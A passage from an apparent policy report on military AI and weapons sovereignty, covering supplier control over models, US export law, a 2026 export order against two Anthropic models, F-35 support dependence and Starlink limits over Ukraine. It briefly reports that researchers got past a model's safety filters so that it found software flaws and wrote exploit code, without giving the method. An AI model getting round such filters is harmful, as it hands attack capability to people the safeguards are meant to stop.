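| Constraint | What the system refuses, and what it passes to a senior person | A question about a target near a hospital goes to the legal adviser |
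| Audit | The records of what the system did | The brigade can see which version and which reports produced an answer |
| Action | Final approval | Only the commander can turn an option into an order |

The definition requires more than keeping a human "in the loop". A commander may personally approve every order but still choose only from options that the supplier's model would produce. Wei and Shu argue that the supplier, which holds no rank, has then helped to set the limits of the decision.

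They describe five ways this can happen. A supplier can write restrictions into the model or the contract. It can issue an update that changes which requests the model will process. It can threaten to withdraw the service, and once staff depend on the model, even the possibility of withdrawal gives the supplier bargaining power. It may also hold the only information that would explain why the model refused a request. Finally, officers may get used to what the model does easily and stop asking for anything else. None of this requires bad intentions, so a supplier's loyalty would not prevent it.

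Wei and Shu propose putting state-owned software between the model and the people who act on its output. The model receives a task and returns its analysis in a standard format. The state's software checks the result against the military's rules, sends difficult cases to a senior officer, records what happened and waits for approval. Because a second model would return the same format, the ministry could switch suppliers without rebuilding everything else. The design also needs a fallback for when no suitable model is available. Wei and Shu test the whole arrangement by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

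The same idea would work differently in the drone. Its maker could write the flight software to accept recognition models from two companies, if both ran on the same chip and reported targets in the same format. The ministry could then replace one model without replacing the aircraft.

Wei and Shu make a conceptual argument without experiments, and they withhold the details of their own design as trade secrets. They accept that ending commercial dependence altogether may be unrealistic, and aim instead to stop it from turning into control over decisions.

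Cooke's paper for CSIS deals with the contracts such a system would need. The British defence ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, already tells officials to check foreign export controls so that the ministry stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate its AI. However, the ministry's standard contract terms cover patents, designs and technical documents, and nobody wrote them with training data or model weights in mind. A right to access the weights is also of little use if the supplier has gone bankrupt or refuses to cooperate.

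Cooke would therefore have a neutral third party hold a copy of the weights, the training data and the configuration files, an arrangement called escrow. The contract would name a successor, give the ministry the right to take over the work, and set a minimum notice period before the supplier could withdraw or materially change the service. Suppliers would provide the tools and documents needed to run the model elsewhere. They would also have to disclose which other models their product incorporates and which countries host the computing, because a British company may be selling software that depends on a foreign model.

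Netta Goussac argues in an essay for SIPRI that many design decisions that determine how a military can use an AI system are made during procurement. A finished commercial product arrives sooner than one developed to the military's specifications, but the buyer has had less control over its design, development and testing. Her argument applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers.

People who emphasise these powers still see value in a domestic industry. Cooke thinks Britain's claims about sovereign capability are credible only if it has its own specialist AI suppliers. For example, a ministry that recovers a model's weights from escrow still needs engineers who know what to do with them.

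### Buy from allies

The governments that resisted the design authority rule were mainly concerned about having too few weapons when a war begins. Full authority over a missile's design does not help an army if the missile arrives after the war. Santopinto links their hurry to the need to support Ukraine and to the risk of a wider war in Europe by 2030. The governments also doubted that European industry could always meet the most pressing needs.

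The other argument for buying American is about alliance ties. Baltic and Central European governments hope that buying American will keep them under American protection, and Santopinto finds some of the same hope in Germany. For a small country on Russia's border, this can be a rational trade. It accepts some American say over its weapons in return for a better chance that American forces will come to its aid, which may matter more than anything its own industry could build.

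In May 2019, two senior American officials, Ellen Lord at the Pentagon and Andrea Thompson at the State Department, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief to object to the European Defence Fund's restrictions. Santopinto cites their letter as evidence that Washington regarded the Fund's conditions as protectionist. The United States and Britain wanted companies from NATO countries outside the EU, or at least their European subsidiaries, to play a larger part.

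Licensed production is one intermediate form of buying from allies. In 2023 Germany and the Netherlands wanted EU money to cover American weapons built under licence in Europe, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The buyer would get a proven design built in Europe, while the American company would keep the intellectual property.

Wei and Shu mention that NATO has bought the Maven Smart System, an American military AI system that grew out of a Pentagon project to extract intelligence from huge volumes of sensor data. Allies who use the same system should find it easier to share information during an operation, and a country that insists on its own system may have to pay to connect it to the shared one. Wei and Shu dispute that this requires shared models. They would let each ally choose its own model and have the allies agree on common formats for data, records and approvals.

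In civilian AI, the argument for buying abroad is mostly about capability. According to Cornelißen, Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks it is unrealistic to expect a competitive European laboratory for the most advanced models. He thinks Europe should build applications on models it buys. By this reasoning, a strict domestic rule could leave the brigade's officers with a weaker assistant than their allies have, and possibly a weaker one than their enemy has.

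The countries that want to buy from allies accept that EU funding should prioritise European sovereignty, but they argue for exceptions, at least in the short term. Poland wants technology transferred along with the foreign equipment it buys, and it finds South Korea attractive partly because Korean law makes such transfers easier. Santopinto thinks Poland has learned from its history not to rely entirely on any ally.

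### Make the supplier obey

Anthropic is an American company, but that did not reassure the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the department was pressing four leading laboratories to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Anthropic had not agreed, and officials were considering ending the relationship. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes how defence leaders realised that the company had become indispensable and that they might lose access to its models.

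The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Washington think tank, defends the department's position on democratic grounds. After a court ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose an AI company's directors. AFPI says decisions about the conduct of war must therefore stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

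AFPI also argues, on practical grounds, that a commander cannot be sure a critical technology will work when needed if its supplier can withhold it, alter it or set conditions on its use. It considers this an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. Wei and Shu make much the same point about the threat of withdrawal, but they would deal with it through software and spare models rather than by demanding obedience.

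Mensch, the leading advocate of buying European, agrees with AFPI about who should decide how military AI is used. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in an interview reported in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He thinks a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to decide, and promises customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". Mistral earns 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue from defence, and its military customers include Singapore and Luxembourg as well as France.

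Anthropic replies that the people who build a model know where it is unreliable, and may decline to supply it for uses that depend on its reliability. A developer that has seen its model make confident mistakes in testing has some reason to refuse to let it select human targets without supervision. The buyer may not know enough to make that judgement. Goussac describes the performance of military AI as opaque and expensive to test. Cooke cites a 2025 British parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had limited influence on purchasing decisions. A model can also pass its tests and then fail six months later because conditions have changed.

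The company also denies that it has a veto in practice. In its filing to the federal appeals court in Washington, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it cites its lack of access after deployment, which the California court later confirmed.

The two sides are closer than their language makes them sound. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and Mensch reserves the right to choose his customers. Neither side claims that a developer must sell to the military, so they disagree about the conditions it may attach if it does. A developer could share what it knows as a warning and let the commander decide, which AFPI would presumably accept. But Anthropic wanted binding terms, and it would have no remedy if a commander under pressure ignored a warning.

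The United States also considers where a model comes from. Congress has excluded DeepSeek by name, and in a draft purchasing clause of March 2026 the federal government asked for American systems and the right to any lawful use of them. This suggests that the American position is that a domestic supplier is useful only if it also does what the government asks. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for classified networks, which give it alternatives if one of them refuses, as those who favour replaceable models would advise.

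### Six questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as who should decide on the use of force, but much of it depends on six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Can a foreign government stop supply through export law? Those who want to buy at home say it can and will. Those who buy from allies are betting that it seldom happens to a friend. If such laws also reach software the buyer already holds, owning a copy of the weights protects a ministry less than it seems to.

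2. Can a supplier disable equipment that is already in service? Mensch fears that foreign adversaries could do this to European forces, while Anthropic says it has no such power over its models on classified networks. If suppliers generally cannot do it, a buyer who holds a working copy has less to fear from a foreign company.

3. Do offsets and local production let the buyer change the software? Poland's plan to learn from its foreign purchases assumes that useful knowledge comes with the technology. A factory that builds a missile under licence may never receive the code that guides it.

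4. Does a domestic supplier do what its government wants? The case for buying at home largely depends on this, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gives a reason to doubt it.

5. Does a model's origin show how it will behave? If models from one country share certain refusals or political leanings, a ministry has reason to ask about origin even when it holds the weights and has a free hand to use them. If they do not, it would learn more by testing each model.

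6. What does a state need in order to freeze, change or replace a model, and what does it cost? Replaceability is worth little if the replacement takes longer than the crisis. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who have come to rely on it takes much longer.

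## Whether a foreign government can stop supply through export law

A government can use export law to stop supply to an ally, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off all its allies at once from two AI models. The legal power it used is decades old. American export law still applies to goods after they leave the country, and a single American part can bring a weapon designed and built by a European company under that law. The controls are set out in two sets of regulations, one for arms and one mainly for commercial technology.

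### How one part brings a weapon under ITAR

ITAR, the regulations for arms, covers everything on the US Munitions List, a catalogue of weapons, their parts, and related technical data and services. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.55 Access Information* (2022), the State Department controls export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and retransfer to a new user within the same country. An item that contains a listed article also comes under ITAR, as Stony Brook University explains in guidance for its researchers.

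Suppose the hypothetical drone, with its €200,000 of components, contains one American navigation unit that is on the list and cost €500. The unit makes up 0.25 per cent of the component cost, so it hardly affects the EU's 35 per cent cap. Under ITAR, however, the whole drone cannot be transferred without American permission. A ministry that wants to give 50 of them to Ukraine must ask the State Department, just as it would if the drones were made entirely in the United States. The maker can remove this requirement only by replacing the unit.

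Santopinto notes that even a component made in Europe by an American-controlled company can have the same effect.

ITAR may well cover recognition software that an American company developed specially for a missile, and the software would then affect a European drone in the same way as the navigation unit. ITAR ordinarily does not cover a commercial language model, even if an army uses it, because the intended use after export does not by itself determine whether an article is covered. But the State Department can extend ITAR to any article that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage", so a model that a ministry bought as commercial software could be covered later.

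### The Commerce Department's tests

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out their scope. An item of American origin remains subject to the EAR "wherever located", but whether moving it requires a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user. A product made abroad can also be subject to them because of what it contains or how it was made.

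The content test measures what share of the product's value comes from American parts that would need a Commerce licence for the destination. The maker must therefore first classify each American part, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* instructs. Suppose the drone sells for €300,000, has no ITAR parts and contains €60,000 of parts that count. Their share is 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent limit for most destinations, so the maker can sell the drone to Poland without American permission. With €90,000 of such parts, the share would be 30 per cent and the EAR would apply. For a few embargoed countries the limit is 10 per cent. According to the bureau's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, many military parts that Commerce controls have no allowance if the product is going to a country under an American arms embargo.

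This calculation uses the value of the whole product, whereas the EU's uses the cost of its components, so a product can pass one test and fail the other. A drone with €75,000 of American parts would exceed the European cap, at 37.5 per cent of component cost, but fall outside the American regulations, at exactly 25 per cent of product value.

Software updates are more exposed to American export law than the drone itself. Some American software can count towards the 25 per cent allowance when it is bundled with the drone, but software sent separately has no such allowance. If the drone's recognition model is American and its weights are not public, a European maker that sends a new version to a customer abroad is re-exporting an American item, however little it costs, though usually the maker may need no licence for this.

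The test of how a product was made applies regardless of how much American content it has. Suppose a European company makes the drone's landing gear from European metal, using American drawings for military equipment that Commerce controls. The gear contains nothing American, but it is the "direct product" of American technology. The EAR cover it if it belongs to the same military category and is going to a country on one of the lists attached to the rule, but not if it is going to Poland. The Bureau can also write to an individual company to say that one of these rules covers something it makes abroad.

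### Building without American parts

European companies have tried to escape these controls by leaving out American parts. The best-known attempt followed a 1999 US law that put commercial satellites and their parts under ITAR, after which the US government stopped approving launches on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, spent several years redesigning its satellites to use parts it believed were free of ITAR. Chinese rockets launched several of the redesigned satellites from the mid-2000s. In 2004 the European Space Agency began a programme to develop European versions of critical components.

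The ITAR-free claim proved false. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle State Department charges that it had exported microelectronics without the licences ITAR required. Some of its parts were in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia Space had spent years avoiding American control, but it still depended on American suppliers to classify their parts correctly. It blamed them for misclassifying the parts and gave up the product line. The United States has since moved most commercial satellites to the EAR, but a satellite bound for China, even if only for launch, is still controlled if it contains any amount of the relevant American content.

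France had a similar problem when Egypt wanted to buy more Rafale fighters with the SCALP cruise missile. SCALP contained an American component controlled under ITAR, and the United States withheld its approval. In July 2018 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, told a parliamentary committee that France was at the Americans' mercy in such cases. She said the missile's maker, MBDA, would have to invest in a similar component outside ITAR, but she could not say whether it would be ready in time. MBDA reportedly replaced the part, and Egypt ordered another 30 Rafales in 2021, although the missile was probably not the only cause of the delay in the order. Replacing the part removed the American veto over SCALP, but not over other French weapons with ITAR-controlled parts.

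Sweden has lived with a much larger dependence. Its Gripen fighter uses engines based on General Electric designs, so each export needs American approval. Sweden knew the risk, because in 1978 the United States had stopped it from selling India the Viggen, an earlier fighter whose engine was also derived from an American one. Relying on American consent has mostly worked for the Gripen, which the United States has approved for several buyers, including Hungary, the Czech Republic, Thailand and Brazil. Sweden has not replaced the engine, which would mean redesigning and recertifying much of the aircraft.

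These cases give some support both to buying at home and to buying from allies. The United States does use these powers against friendly countries' exports, even over a small component. But it mostly objected to where the weapons were going, and France and Sweden could keep using their own.

The remedy also works poorly for AI. MBDA could remove one component from its missile, but a European company that has retrained an American model cannot remove the American pretraining and would have to start from different weights. Satellite navigation, which the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) mentions, may be a closer comparison. The possibility that the United States could deny others the GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for its own complete system, Galileo.

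### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model, when prompted with this method, identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

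The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. Every model it later tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw.

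Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence, which required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of two Anthropic models to any destination or any "foreign person". The order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

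Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

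The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the restrictions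 on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The model returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained with the government's involvement. The filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Foreign customers who had never tried the bypass got a more restrictive product because of talks between Anthropic and the American government. Export law gave that government some influence over the model's behaviour as well as its supply. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to future models for testing.

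### Whether access counts as an export

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority to issue the order. When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sends and receives only text. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

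Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Showing a foreigner in the United States a controlled program's source code, the version that people write and read, can count as an export, but giving them the object code does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. Commerce might argue that Fable's answers are exports because a rival could train a copy of the model on them, a technique called distillation. But it is hard to see why that should make an answer an export if laborious reconstruction does not make object code one.

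Commerce had a better argument about individual answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, because the EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. But to justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such instructions, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

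The order's breadth was also hard to defend. One of the regulations Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in named countries, yet the order applied equally to users such as a hospital in Leeds. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him for the evidence and whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, while the case was pending.

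These doubts are little comfort to an ally, because Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any court could consider them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions Microsoft's promise to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its European services. That promise is useful, but a lawsuit could take months, and a brigade might have no assistant in the meantime.

### Who lost what

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but called them "a shared challenge" (Euronews, 2026). He said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission was also assessing the practical consequences, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. French President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist"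 in some respects. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

No allied armed force appears to have reported losing a service. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, listed researchers, companies and hospitals among the British users who were cut off. The clearest known loss in a defence organisation was at the US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost the model, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions.

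The absence of military losses is weak evidence that allies are safe, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and no army would have certified it for operations in that time. If the order had come a year later, or had also covered Opus 4.8, the results could have been much worse. Allies did lose some ability to find weaknesses in their own networks, although some organisations kept an older research version, Mythos Preview. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* names the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco.

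Foreign access remained uneven after the order ended. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, and by then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

The case offers evidence both for and against buying from allies. The United States restored access in under three weeks, and pressure from its own industry probably helped. But the order treated NATO members the same as Russia, and the first partners to get Mythos 5 back were American. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile. The Surrey paper suggests that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, because a contract with the company would not have bound Lutnick. A treaty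 might not have stopped him either, but breaking it would have damaged diplomatic relations.

### What such an order can reach

An order of this kind binds people and companies, so it can stop an American developer from answering requests, supplying new versions or sending engineers. It can also reach an American company's data centre in Frankfurt, because the order applied to foreign persons wherever they were. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic still had to re-enable Fable 5 on the three big American cloud services.

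Washington cannot delete weights from an air-gapped machine in Poland by sending a letter, but it can stop a remote service within hours. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and that remote access is the doubtful case. On his reading, Washington's legal claim is strongest over copies it cannot switch off and weakest over remote services.

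| What the buyer has | Likely effect of a similar order | Remaining legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an American company's cloud | The service stops | The buyer's other software may still send requests to the banned model |
| A copy in a government cloud run by an American company | The operator may have to block access, even if the copy is abroad | The operator is exposed to American penalties |
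| Closed American weights on the buyer's own air-gapped machines | The model keeps running, without new versions or support | Passing the copy on may require a licence |
| An American open-weight model, already downloaded | The model keeps running | Small, if the weights count as published |
| A closed American model inside each drone | The drones keep flying, but new weights may not arrive | Giving the drones to another country may require a licence |

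A ministry that already holds a copy of a model is still exposed to US export law, because closed weights of American origin stay under the EAR abroad. The June letter covered re-export and in-country transfer as well as export. Continuing to use the copy on the same machines would probably involve none of these, but giving the weights to an allied army, or to a local contractor for retraining, might. Washington would be very unlikely to prosecute a friendly defence ministry, but it could refuse the ministry's next licence or penalise a contractor with business in the United States, whose lawyers might therefore stop the work.

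A more ordinary risk for connected systems is that they may call a model that has been suspended. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every tool that might send requests to the suspended models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. A command-post assistant set to switch automatically would have failed on 12 June, while one that stayed on Opus 4.8 would have kept working.

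Open-weight models are the least exposed to export controls. The EAR exclude unclassified software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as by downloading it from a public website. An American model published this way should therefore be outside the regulations, and a ministry that has downloaded it can retrain and share it. A developer's licence that limits who may redistribute the weights could weaken this protection.

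The Surrey paper warns against relying too heavily on this fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, a country that used an American model and kept a Chinese one in reserve could lose access to both because of decisions in Washington.

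## Whether a supplier can disable equipment already in service

An export order binds people and companies. Whether it also stops equipment that a buyer already owns depends on what that equipment still needs from its supplier. A supplier, or the government that directs it, can make a delivered system fail by five means:

1. sending a command that shuts it down from a distance, which is a kill switch in the strict sense
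2. letting a licence or a cryptographic key expire
3. ending a live service, such as a satellite link, that the system relies on all the time
4. withholding updates and mission data, the files that tell a weapon what it is likely to meet
5. withholding spare parts and repairs

### How quickly each one works

A supplier can send a command to disable equipment remotely in seconds, but only if the equipment is connected. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the recipients found that it had been locked remotely. A connection installed for another purpose can also make this possible. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested a Chinese electric bus and found that the maker could in theory stop it through the mobile connection used for software updates.

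A supplier can disable equipment without connecting to it by declining to renew a key whose expiry date is stored in the equipment. In December 2018, millions of customers of the British network O2 lost mobile data for most of a day because a software certificate in Ericsson's equipment had accidentally been allowed to expire. Military GPS receivers need secret keys, which the United States issues and regularly changes. A receiver without current keys has to use the civilian signal, which is easier to jam or fake.

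When a provider ends a live service, the customer loses it immediately. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, contrasts a satellite connection with a tank or an artillery shell. An army that buys a shell has it, whereas the owner of a satellite network keeps technical control over where, when and how the connection works.

Withholding updates takes weeks or months to have an effect, depending on how fast the enemy changes its equipment. Withholding spares usually takes longer. The United States stopped supporting Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, and Iran kept some of them flying for more than forty years by stripping other aircraft, smuggling parts and making its own. A newer aircraft would probably not last nearly as long. *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an analysis by the military technology site TWZ, argues that the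 more advanced a weapon is, the faster it degrades without support.

### The F-35: the claim and the denials

Twenty countries have joined the programme for the F-35, Lockheed Martin's American stealth fighter. Rumours that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable an ally's F-35s spread in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. EurAsian Times' *NO “Kill Switch” In F-35!* covers the best-known version, which came from the head of communications at Hensoldt, a German radar maker. He said the kill switch was more than a rumour but offered no proof, and added that grounding the aircraft through its mission planning system would be much easier.

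Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said on 5 March that he had no indication that the F-35 could be disabled remotely. Two days later, the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use it in its own defence. Lockheed Martin circulated both statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) notes that two American allies had by then said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans. Defence Industry Europe's *International operators reaffirm sovereign control and operational independence of F-35 fleet* reports that Britain, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and the Czech Republic also said they could operate their fleets independently.

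All of these parties had a reason to deny that the F-35 has a kill switch. Lockheed wants to sell aircraft, and the governments had to defend an expensive purchase. Most of them also cannot check, because they do not have the source code. Even so, this narrow denial is probably true. TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch in any F-35, and points out that using one would breach contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet. An enemy that found the mechanism could also use it against American pilots.

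But the denials cover only a remote command and the need for consent. The Swiss statement acknowledges that full independence would require Switzerland to develop the whole system and its components, and describes this as unrealistic.

### What the aircraft needs from the United States

The F-35 depends on a logistics network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with ODIN. The network manages maintenance and the supply of parts, and ground crews use it to load mission data before take-off and collect the aircraft's recordings after landing. Buyers have long disliked how much passes through it, and several have built firewalls to protect their data. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*, reported from Pentagon documents that two countries had once threatened to leave.

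The most sensitive items on the network are the mission data files, which hold models of the signals that enemy radars and other equipment emit. The aircraft's software compares these models with sensor readings to identify threats and to plot the route on which enemy defences are least likely to detect the aircraft. A mission data file therefore does for the F-35 roughly what the weights do for the hypothetical drone. An aircraft with an old file can still fly, but it may fail to recognise a new Russian radar.

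An American air force unit, the Partner Support Complex, programs and tests these files for eleven countries, including Britain, Norway, Italy, Japan and Poland. The countries pay the whole cost, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the continental United States. If a Polish squadron meets an unfamiliar radar, its aircraft cannot recognise the radar until the work is done in America, and the squadron could lose pilots if that work is delayed by a few weeks.

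Withholding spares and repairs is the slowest way for a supplier to disable equipment. Many electronic units are sealed to satisfy export controls, and a squadron has to send them to designated workshops because nobody in its own country knows how to repair them. According to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), Lockheed says it gives customers the data they need to sustain the aircraft. TWZ says the company keeps key data rights and so controls most maintenance. Both could be right, since a crew can have the data it needs to replace a unit and still be unable to repair one.

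This dependence became more serious in 2026, for reasons unrelated to politics. Scanlon (2026), in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, reports that Congress's audit office found the share of F-35s able to perform all their missions had fallen to 25 per cent in fiscal year 2025. Later that month, the head of the programme warned that the fleet had outgrown its support system (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). F-35 users draw on a shared pool of parts. When parts are this scarce, Washington could ground an ally's aircraft without cutting the ally off, by supplying its own squadrons first, and the ally would struggle to show that the cause was anything other than a shortage.

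### Britain, Israel and Turkey

In March 2006, Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate and upgrade it independently, which in practice meant access to the source code. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair promised in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed the next agreement in December. Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft's mission data. The analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says that the United States finally refused this request in 2009 because it judged that its partners were already committed and would trust it to act in good faith. The United States also withheld the source code from every partner.

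Britain got a laboratory that it shares with Australia at an American air base in Florida. British staff can write British mission data there, which gives them real influence over what the aircraft recognises, but they need American permission to be on the base. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* cites Britain's ability to add non-American weapons as proof of its independence. Yet Britain does not expect its F-35s to carry the European Meteor missile until the early 2030s, partly because the work depends on a delayed American upgrade. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that a country could if necessary "jailbreak" the F-35 like an iPhone. He did not explain how, and a country that succeeded would still lack spare parts.

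Israel negotiated much more than Britain did. It is allowed to operate its F-35s outside the logistics network, install its own software and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. It still gets spare parts from abroad, and it is listed among the countries for which the American unit programs mission data. No other buyer has such a deal, but buying a foreign aircraft did not by itself rule one out. Israel evidently either had bargaining power that Britain lacked or used its bargaining power before committing to the aircraft.

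The United States, with the support of other partners, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles, although Turkish companies had been major suppliers of F-35 parts for years. Turkey did not receive aircraft it had already paid for, so it had no F-35s in service when it was removed. No government has yet cut off support for F-35s that an ally was flying, so nobody outside the programme can say with confidence how long those aircraft could keep flying without it.

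Some analysts think the F-35 gets too much attention. Justin Bronk of the British institute RUSI accepts that the dependence on America is real, but argues that a country which also relies on America for its targeting, satellite links, reconnaissance and munitions has bigger problems than mission data. He estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. Greg Bagwell, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, adds that the dependence is partly mutual, since BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, earned 42 per cent of its 2023 revenue in the United States. Those sales give both countries a reason to avoid a quarrel.

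### The speed limit over Ukraine

Providers have already cut off live services. Ukraine's armed forces have relied since 2022 on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. They also use Starshield, a more heavily encrypted military version that the US government controls. Musk showed that he could limit Starlink in 2022, when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack by naval drones.

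*‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, overnight into 14 October 2026, Starlink terminals on moving drones and vehicles began dropping out at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres per hour. Ukraine's forces had no warning. By the next day, terminals worked at up to about 160 km/h, still far too slow for interceptor drones chasing Russian jet-powered drones at around 400 km/h. One commander said the limit had halted his unit's medium-range strikes.

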